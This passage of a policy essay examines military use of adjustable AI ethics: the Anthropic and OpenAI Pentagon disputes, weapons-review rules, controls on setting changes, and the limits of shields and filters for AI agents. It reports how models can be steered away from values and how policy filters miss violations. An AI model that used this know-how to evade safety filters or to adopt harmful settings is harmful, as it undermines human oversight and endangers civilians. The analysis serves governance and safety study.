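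| How the supplier checks | No direct view of use | Its own monitoring software and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's main advantage over Anthropic, which had only a promise, is that it can check whether the Pentagon is following the contract. OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it, and its own engineers work with the government. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, though it does not expect to do so.

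OpenAI's published contract wording is weaker than its red lines. OpenAI promises "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where some rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon dropped such a rule, the clause would forbid less. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not matter. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without one, so lawyers could argue either way about whether later policy changes apply.

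OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. This is an obstacle for a drone that might lose its connection, but less so for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could receive its targets from a distant server. The monitoring software would then have to detect that the model was supplying targets.

The agreement's limits on surveillance became stricter within days. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This covers the legal gap that Amodei had described, although "deliberate" leaves room for data the military collects by accident. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon had accepted a limit from OpenAI close to one it had refused from Anthropic.

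Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. He later apologised for its tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. If OpenAI's account is right, its technical checks go well beyond anything Anthropic had on Claude Gov. But the public has seen only OpenAI's description of them and a few paragraphs of the contract.

### Two courts and two laws

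The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Lin, who heard one of the cases, suspended the government's actions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the ruling permanently blocked the designation challenged in Lin's court. The law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

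Much of the ruling concerns whether a supplier can change a model after delivery. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude on Pentagon systems. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's conclusion that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology.

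Michael's fear of drift had some basis, but the danger comes from replacing models. A new model may behave differently under the same instructions, as later versions of several models did in Li and colleagues' tests. A model already on a Pentagon server will not gradually turn against its users. Changes between versions can occur with any supplier, however loyal, and Hegseth's order to install new models within 30 days of release makes them more frequent and leaves less time to look for them.

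The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered it, according to the order reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that, in the judges' view, the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war outweighed the financial harm to one company.

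On 25 September the same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before them did not require a bad motive.

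Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing about contractual promises, but the judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude itself. Nearly every large AI company does the same, as EdgeRunner AI's benchmark shows. OpenAI's models refused far more of the veterans' questions than Anthropic's did, and OpenAI controls live safety software that it can update during a war. Under the majority's reasoning, that arrangement could look riskier than a model its maker cannot access.

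Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction between open and hidden restrictions is useful whatever the statute means, because a customer can plan around a known restriction or buy something else, but might discover a hidden one only during a battle. The majority would answer that a supplier willing to enforce open restrictions might one day add secret ones. Testing each new model would reduce that risk but could not rule it out.

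### The position in December 2026

Lin's ruling and the appeals court's ruling both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may therefore bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' military work, but the rest of the government may use Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

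Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction.

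In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Pentagon officials were moving classified work from Anthropic's model to other systems and had begun to use advanced models tuned for the military. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

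Michael repeated the case against Anthropic on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who supplies the Pentagon if not weapons developers. The bans he described are much broader than the two restrictions Lin found in the negotiations. If contractors' ordinary commercial terms contain such bans, his complaint is fair, but the two sides were not disputing those terms in February.

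OpenAI still supplies the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company restated its three red lines in July and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. It is unclear how those red lines fit with Trump's June memorandum. The government may tolerate them because the contract ties them to existing law and policy, which lets officials say they are no limit at all.

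### Lawfulness as an outer limit

"Any lawful use" excludes some conduct, such as a medic using the low-fairness instruction in ways that breach Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention. The same law binds the Pentagon whichever company's model it uses, and no supplier can relax it to win a sale. In those respects, the law is a better outer limit than a company's terms of service.

The weakness of a contract that allows any lawful use is that the user decides what the law permits. This matters little when the rule is as clear as Article 12, but a great deal for proportionality, which has no agreed limit on civilian deaths. Israel's army maintained that its methods were lawful both before and after it raised its limit for junior militants to 20 civilian deaths. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use could have objected to the change under its contract only by disputing the army's reading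 of the law.

Outside review can correct a bad interpretation, but it usually comes after the strike. The United Nations mission on the Minab school, for example, reported after the children had died. Both Anthropic cases show that American courts will examine how the Pentagon treats a supplier. But the judges in Washington hesitated to interfere with even a wartime purchasing decision, and would probably be more reluctant to rule on a choice of targets.

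The Pentagon also writes some of the rules it must follow. In the January strategy, Hegseth set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. If the board waives a rule, conduct that the rule prohibited may become permitted under the same contract. A series of such waivers would be setting drift, even if the words "any lawful use" did not change.

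Sometimes no legal rule covers a practice. The use of purchased data, Amodei's example, is lawful, so the Pentagon's formula allows it. Defenders of the formula can reply that Congress should close the gap, and Congress does have the better claim to decide. Until Congress acts, the only limits on the practice are those that a supplier or the Pentagon chooses to accept.

The two sides disagree less than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier and offered to help it switch, while Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. They still disagree about whether a company can remain a supplier and keep its limits, and whether the government can punish it for trying. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from some of the punishment, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to buy a model with limits.

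### Limits that the supplier can change

A supplier's limit constrains most of the people who might misuse a system, because even a general cannot retrain the model or rewrite the contract. But the supplier can change the limit at any time, and the Pentagon can press the supplier to do so. The arrangement resembles the override on Arkin's governor, which lets two people set a prohibition aside if they agree.

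Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser policy than its other customers, then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It bases its ban on autonomous weapons on the reliability of today's models, and Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Lifting a safety limit makes sense once the danger has gone, but in his public statements on the dispute, Amodei named no test that a model would have to pass first, so outsiders could not tell a justified change from giving in to commercial pressure. OpenAI tightened its contract within days, and could loosen it as quickly if the Pentagon agreed.

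Customers can also escape a limit by changing supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and the range of answer rates in the benchmark shows how much they differ. A customer with its own copy of a model can also train it to refuse less. EdgeRunner AI built its military model from an openly released OpenAI model that had refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions.

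Even if neither company changed its red lines, those limits would cover only a small part of what armies do with AI. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to rank targets in Iran because humans approved the strikes. They would also have allowed it to help plan strikes whether the casualty limit was zero or 20, because the company let the military set that number.

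## Who may change a setting under weapons reviews and Pentagon rules

Anthropic left the casualty limit to the military, so only the military's own rules can restrict changes to it. Most of those rules require checks before a weapon enters service, but they are much less clear about what should happen when an operator changes an ethical setting a year later.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

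Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy.

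The article does not specify how much an old weapon must change before it counts as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after a first review. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, also requires a legal review of their "acquisition, procurement, or modification".

It is debatable whether changing a setting counts as a modification. A pilot who changes the delay on a bomb's fuse is using a function the reviewers knew about, so nobody reviews the bomb again. An operator who picks a new value from a menu is arguably doing the same. But an ethical setting can change whom a weapon attacks, which is central to whether its use is lawful. Suppose a drone fires only when it is 95 per cent certain that its target is a tank. Lawyers might approve it for use near a town, but not if an operator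 could lower the threshold to 60 per cent, even though the hardware and code would be identical.

The sensible solution is for reviewers to approve a range of settings, so that only a change outside the range needs a new review. Article 36 does not explicitly require this, and a state that reviewed only the factory settings could still claim to have complied.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

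The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and the current text from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so a commander could argue that choosing the settings before launch is enough.

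Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect bases and ships from incoming missiles. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version and fall outside what the officials approved. Comparing it with the approved version is a useful defence against setting drift, because several small changes can add up to a substantial one. However, someone has to track the combined effect of those changes, and the directive gives no measure of "substantially".

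The testing rules are broader. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's head of operational testing can also order extra tests for each new "operating state", which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The definition could include a number an operator has typed in, but testing officials could equally treat that number as an ordinary input.

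Even then, the tests might miss the problem. They are meant to find weapons that do not work as intended or designed, and a weapon that correctly applies a lower threshold is working as intended. The directive counts civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows as an unintended engagement, so testers should catch plainly unlawful results. But they would have less reason to object to a setting that made the weapon harsher while arguably keeping it within the law.

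The directive's provisions on tampering target "unauthorized parties", so they would not stop a commander who has the right to change a setting. The directive also requires proof that people can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming would also make it easier to loosen a restraint.

Applied to some of the changes discussed so far, the directive gives these answers:

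| Change after approval | New senior approval? | New legal review? | New tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon approved against vehicles may now attack people | Yes, unless waived | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier replaces the AI model in an autonomous weapon | If the algorithm differs substantially | Probably | Yes |
| An operator lowers the certainty an autonomous weapon needs to fire | Only if outside the original approval | Unclear | If officials treat it as a new operating state |
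| A commander raises the casualty limit for piloted aircraft | No | No | No |
| A medic lowers the fairness setting in triage software | No | No | No |

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is a directive that covers only weapons, so it does not apply to DARPA's triage machines.

The status of targeting software is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data and selects targets. Under that definition, lowering a threshold like Lavender's could count as modifying a weapon. The proposal would have less effect if officials classed the software as semi-autonomous because a human approves each target. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review.

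The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test changes and conduct legal reviews. Congress has since required the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, under *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* in the defence act for 2026.

### The update due in September 2026

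In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. As of early December, the January 2023 text was still the latest published version. The Pentagon may have issued a newer one without making it public, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

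The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), AI systems in the field must be "robust, steerable, controllable". Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the directive's new purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. An alignable decision-maker could fully meet both requirements because it follows whatever profile its commander chooses. The requirements would help against a supplier that changed a weapon's behaviour without permission, but they do not limit which profile a commander may choose.

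A later Pentagon memo limits repeat safety reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that he reissued it in November. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

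Much of this is reasonable, because a base under drone attack can't wait months for a second office to repeat the first one's work. But under the memo, it matters whether an ethical setting is part of a weapon's "configuration". If it isn't, an approval given at a cautious setting could carry over to a reckless one. The memo also makes requests easier to approve than to refuse. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that every refusal needs a signed explanation and must go to a central task force.

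### AI that starts actions while a human monitors

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not release it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human now starts each action, but the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

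These predictions do not authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also adds material on reducing civilian harm, warns against relying too much on AI, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

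If the prediction comes true, the choice of settings will matter more. An officer who must start each strike can notice that the proposals have become harsher. When the AI starts the action, the settings determine the outcome unless the person monitoring it notices the problem and intervenes in time. The doctrine says such systems need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any.

### What the GAO survey found

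The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study in October 2026 of how the Pentagon applies its policy on responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence* traces the policy to a 2021 memo with six tenets, including oversight and testing. The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, out of 378 the department had reported. The projects included software for recognising targets.

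KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that promotes the policy had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the policy's plan were unfinished in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs.

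The reported findings do not show whether any of the ten systems had adjustable ethical settings, or who could change them. The GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Some were at an early stage, which may explain part of the lack of alignment with the tenets. The tenets are guidance, so the four projects had not necessarily broken a rule.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, so their answers cannot reflect the effect of Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. That strategy changed the definition of "responsible AI" by adding that models should be free from suppliers' usage limits on lawful military work. A future survey could find better alignment partly because the definition changed.

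The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to ethical settings, because an army that does not monitor a system after deployment may not notice behaviour drift until someone is harmed.

### Practical controls on changing a setting

Directive 3000.09 does not require two people to approve a change of setting, or a system to return to its default afterwards. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro, 2026) discusses human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life. Those ideas suggest several controls on ethical settings that would be fairly easy to add.

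The first is an *approved range*. Lawyers and testers decide which values are acceptable, and the software rejects any others. They need to approve combinations of values, since a cap on affiliation alone did not protect the prisoner in the earlier triage example. There, with affiliation target $a$ and merit target $m$, the difference between the squared distances is

$$d^2_{\text{prisoner}}-d^2_{\text{comrade}}=1.6a+0.8m-1.12.$$

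The comrade goes first whenever this is above zero. Suppose the approved maximums are 0.5 for affiliation and 0.6 for merit. At those settings the result is 0.16, so the approved range permits the unlawful choice. If the maximum for merit is 0.3 instead, the result is −0.08 with both at their maximum, and the prisoner goes first.

Testers should therefore concentrate on the extremes. The expression has no squares or products of the targets, so its highest value always occurs at a corner of the range, where every attribute is at its minimum or maximum. If the prisoner goes first at all four corners, he goes first at every setting in between. With six attributes there are $2^6=64$ corners to test, compared with the 117,649 profiles in Adams and colleagues' test set.

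The shortcut works only for one pair of options with fixed scores, so testers would have to repeat it for many cases. With three or more options, it works only if the same lawful option beats the unlawful one at every corner. It also fails for systems that follow written instructions, because a language model might behave well at both ends of a scale and badly in the middle, so testers need to sample intermediate settings too.

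Changes outside the approved range would require two-person authorisation, and the second person should come from outside the unit. One person should be enough to make a system more restrained, as with Arkin's governor. Crews could still adjust settings within the range on their own, which answers the objection that soldiers under fire have no time to get a second signature.

A log should record the old value, the new value, who changed it and why, and the version of the model in use. Someone outside the unit should keep a copy and compare the latest value with the one reviewers first approved. If a unit raised affiliation from 0.3 by 0.05 a month, each entry would look trivial, but after six months the setting would be 0.6, and with merit at 0.3 the comrade would go ahead of the prisoner.

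Finally, a changed setting could expire. If every loosened limit returned to its default after 24 hours, Israel's order of 7 October 2023 would have lapsed the next day unless the leadership renewed it. Wartime leaders would probably have renewed it, and renewals can become a formality, as approvals to exceed the American casualty limit seem to have done. Also, if a missile defence system went back to holding fire during an attack, its crew could be killed, so the system should warn them well in advance and reset only between engagements.

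These controls would work best against a rogue operator or a unit that slowly loosens its own settings. They are weaker against the ministry, which approves the range of permitted settings and can also widen it.

### Human control and prohibitions

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want limits that apply regardless of a weapon's settings. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on what they target, where and for how long they are used, and their use around civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) supports a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. It argues that machines cannot read the subtle signs of a person's intentions and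 that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what the machines do.

Human Rights Watch also wrote that Hegseth's January strategy had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. That seems wrong, since Bloomberg still described the requirement as current policy in June.

A better setting does not fully answer these objections. Raising the certainty a weapon needs before it fires should reduce mistakes, but no human would have decided to kill the particular person it attacks. But human control is a poor defence against misuse, because the human in control may be the one who lowered the setting. According to Abraham, humans also approved Lavender's targets. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would be a stronger defence against misuse, since no operator could lawfully choose a setting that allowed them. It would not restrict casualty limits for strikes that humans approve.

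On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that human operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software then chose the exact target, believed to be propane tanks. A ban on weapons designed to attack people might not cover a drone aimed at propane tanks. The ICRC's proposed limits on using autonomous weapons near civilians would be more relevant.

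The argument against a ban is that it would cover good and bad uses alike, while requirements can be adapted to each weapon. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Some defences have to react faster than a person can. Automation may also protect civilians. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a human to review, which might have helped in Minab.

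This is a good argument against banning all autonomy in weapons, but a less convincing one against having any prohibitions. Officials need time and independence to apply flexible requirements, and the Pentagon has been giving them less time and leaving oversight posts empty. A few fixed prohibitions would still allow missile defence and map checks.

A UN conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva was to consider whether existing international law on lethal autonomous weapons is enough or new restrictions are needed. Outlook India reported before the conference that states had agreed in September on basic elements for defining these weapons. New rules would add little if they were not binding, because a state that ignored them when changing a weapon's settings would still be accountable only under existing law.

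## Whether a system that fits any moral profile can be guaranteed safe

Approved ranges, second signatures and treaty bans are all meant to keep adjustable systems within bounds. How far they can guarantee safety depends on what the guarantee has to cover. A buyer who tests a triage system at its factory settings learns only how it behaves at those settings, so if a medic can change them, the tests don't show how the system will behave in use.

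### The argument from the worst setting

Let $S$ be the settings that someone can reach, and let $p(s)$ be the probability that the system commits a forbidden act in any one decision at setting $s$. A promise that this probability never exceeds a small number $\delta$ is true only if

$$\max_{s\in S}p(s)\le\delta.$$

If $S$ contains every moral profile, the safety guarantee can be no better than the system's conduct under the worst of them. Neither the average over all settings nor the setting most people would choose affects this limit. Engineering that makes the system match its target profile more closely worsens the problem, because a vicious target then produces vicious conduct more reliably.

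The contents of $S$ depend on who is trying to change the system. A medic may be able to choose only from the values on a menu, while a ministry that owns the code can set nearly any value. A safety guarantee therefore has to specify whose changes it covers.

The argument does not show that adjustable systems are dangerous in practice, since most users may never choose anything close to the worst setting. It also assumes that a bad moral profile leads to forbidden acts, which only tests can establish.

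The benchmark with 117,649 moral profiles shows how wide the range of profiles can be. Adams and colleagues built it from moral questions posted on the forum AskReddit, each with at least two chatbot replies. Three annotators had judged whether each reply agreed with rules of thumb about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Adams and colleagues scored agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, then added the three scores, which gave each of the six morals seven levels.

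One of the paper's test targets sets all six morals to zero. By the paper's definitions, this means harm instead of care, cheating instead of fairness, and oppression, betrayal, subversion and degradation in place of the other four. The scoring method was about as accurate at this target as at the one with every moral at its maximum. Written instructions did notably worse at the all-zero target, because the language models tended to favour replies that scored high on the morals. That tendency gave some accidental protection, and letting a formula make the choice removed much of it.

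The method's accuracy was low. Averaged over all 117,649 profiles, it picked the reply closest to the target 55.1 per cent of the time with a small Llama model and 56.2 per cent with Mistral 7B, where choosing between two replies at random would score 50. On a sample of 60 targets, with repeated scoring, the small Llama model reached 58.1 per cent and a model more than twenty times larger reached 58.9. A system this imprecise could not be guaranteed safe even when set to a virtuous profile. But on a second dataset, about qualities such as helpfulness and length, the larger model raised accuracy from 59.0 to 68.4 per cent, so stronger models may eventually follow moral targets more closely too.

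A profile with loyalty and authority at their maximum and care and fairness at zero may be worse for an army than the all-zero profile. A machine with those settings would obey orders, defend its own side and disregard everyone else, and a careless buyer could mistake it for a good soldier. A machine set to subversion and betrayal would be useless to any commander.

### Good and bad conduct from the same predictions

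In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, changing one line of code turned helpful robots hostile, which shows why a system that allows good settings needs almost nothing more to allow bad ones. About once a second, the assistant robot worked out which of two buttons the robot playing the human was approaching. It then simulated staying still, walking to either button and pointing at either button, assuming the human would go to whichever button it pointed at.

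For each simulated outcome, the assistant took the human's final distance from the wrong button, $d$ metres, and converted it to a value:

$$q_{\text{human}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}.$$

If the buttons are a metre apart, $q_{\text{human}}$ is 0.08 when the human is on the wrong button and almost 1 when the human is on the right one. The assistant calculated the equivalent value for itself, $q_{\text{robot}}$. One line of code determined whether it was a helper that maximised $q_{\text{human}}$, a competitor that maximised $q_{\text{robot}}$ or an aggressor that maximised $-q_{\text{human}}$.

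With the minus sign, the human's mistake is worth −0.08 and the human's success almost −1, so the mistake becomes the better outcome. The aggressor needs the same forecast of the human's movements and the same information about what is good for the human as the helper does.

The scoring formula in Adams and colleagues' system has this property too. In one of their examples, someone asks whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges. The amicable reply scores 0.83 on care and the other scores 0, so a care target of 1 selects the amicable reply and a target of 0 selects the other. Any model that scores care well enough to identify the kind reply can therefore also be used to identify the cruel one.

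Some language models resist bad settings when they make the choice themselves. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that Phi-4 and Claude 4 were hard to steer, especially away from a value. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 could be steered far toward or away from values, including sharply away from benevolence and universalism. Resistance limits the conduct a user can produce, but it varies from value to value and nobody has proved how far it extends. An army could lose it by changing models or by using a formula to make the choice instead of the model.

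Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs governance backed by legislation. In 2016, Winfield still thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, but in a 2018 article for Robohub he expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

The experiment supports that conclusion for the robot Vanderelst and Winfield built, but other designs might be harder to corrupt. Readers of Winfield's 2016 blog post about the experiment objected that a robot's ethics need not be kept in one line of code. One suggested a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that would stop them whenever it predicted harm to a human. Another proposed combining the ethical score with the score for effectiveness, so that reversing the sign would make the robot incompetent as well as malicious. Neither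 design would stop an owner who can replace the processor or rewrite the code, but with either one, fewer people could cause harm with a single edit.

### Restricting the range

A designer can make $S$ smaller by having the software reject some profiles. This need not remove much legitimate choice. If Adams and colleagues' system accepted only the top four of the seven levels for care and fairness, and any level for the other four morals, it would still offer $4^2\times7^4=38{,}416$ profiles.

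The restriction works only if someone can tell in advance which profiles are bad. This is difficult because the same value can be harmless in one case and unlawful in another, as with the affiliation cap in the triage example. Behaviour drift can also make an acceptable profile dangerous even if nobody sets a value outside the permitted range.

Someone must also decide where the boundaries lie. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed three tiers of limits for chatbots that adapt to each user's values: fixed restrictions in national or international law, then limits chosen by the company, then the user's own preferences. Their later article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), specifies that a lower tier cannot violate a higher one. Some conduct, such as inciting genocide, is not open to personalisation at all. In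 the middle tier, one company might allow a chatbot with far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist ones.

In a military version, the law of war would form the top tier, the ministry's and supplier's limits the middle tier, and the medic's or commander's preferences the bottom tier. But Kirk and colleagues suggest complete freedom only for matters such as reading level and style, which pose few risks to other people. They also mention John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would allow people to personalise a model as long as they harm nobody else. A triage setting fails that test because it affects patients who had no part in choosing it.

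The three tiers also work best when different parties control them, because a legislature, a company and a customer have different interests and can check one another. But in an army, the same ministry interprets the law, sets most of the middle tier and commands the users.

### Filtering out forbidden acts

A filter removes forbidden acts from the available choices without changing the settings, as Arkin's governor and the earlier triage filter do. Computer scientists have studied this idea most rigorously in reinforcement learning, where it is called *shielding*. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous actions while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a second program, the shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an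 unsafe choice with a safe one.

Engineers compute the shield in advance from a set of safety rules and a simplified model of the world, treating the problem as a game against the environment. A situation counts as lost if the environment could force a breach of the rules from there, whatever the learner did next. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a lost situation and permits all others.

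One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, up to two litres flow in each second, possibly with no outflow. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Within these limits, the learner is free to find the cheapest way to heat the water.

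Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded learner, whatever its goals, can break the rules only if the real world differs from the model. For an alignable decision-maker, a perfect shield would make $p(s)$ zero at every setting, a guarantee that no choice of profile can provide.

The requirement for an accurate model is hard to meet. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system classifies an object correctly. A water tank is simple enough to model accurately, but nobody has such a model of a battlefield, where the shield would need to identify civilians as reliably as a gauge measures a water level.

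Engineers can allow for some uncertainty about the world. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields can violate safety if they rely on a single estimate of each probability, and uses ranges instead. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply a similar idea to sensors that misread their surroundings. Their shield permits an action only if it has at least a probability $\beta$ of being acceptable under every error rate in an estimated range. If $\gamma$ is the minimum probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one step, then over $H$ steps

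$$\Pr(\text{safe throughout})\ge(\beta\gamma)^H.$$

With $\gamma=1$, as in all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test systems, and $\beta=0.99$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 82 per cent over 20 steps and 37 per cent over 100. The actual probability can be much higher, but the guaranteed minimum falls with every decision. The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the range estimated from earlier data. An army could easily break that condition by moving a system from a desert to a city.

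Filters for language models come with weaker assurances. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into automatic checks on the actions of AI agents and tests them on simulated retail and airline tasks. In one comparison of 456 simulations per condition, violations fell from 188 without the checks to 40 with them, and the agents did not become less active.

Some violations get through because the filter lacks the fact that makes an act forbidden. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents in 300 risky cases of this kind. They broke the rules in 95.3 per cent of cases when their instructions omitted the rules, and in 40.7 per cent when their instructions included them. Filters that react to explicit cues in the text caught only 37 to 44 per cent of the violations. A checker with complete information about the simulated world did much better, with 87 to 95 per cent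 accuracy depending on the model, but it still missed some. A filter that read only the targeting database would have passed the Minab school strike because it too would have lacked the fact that made the act forbidden.

### What a filter leaves to the settings

Suppose a filter misses 2 per cent of the forbidden acts a system proposes, and the system makes 1,000 decisions. The settings determine how many forbidden acts reach the filter.

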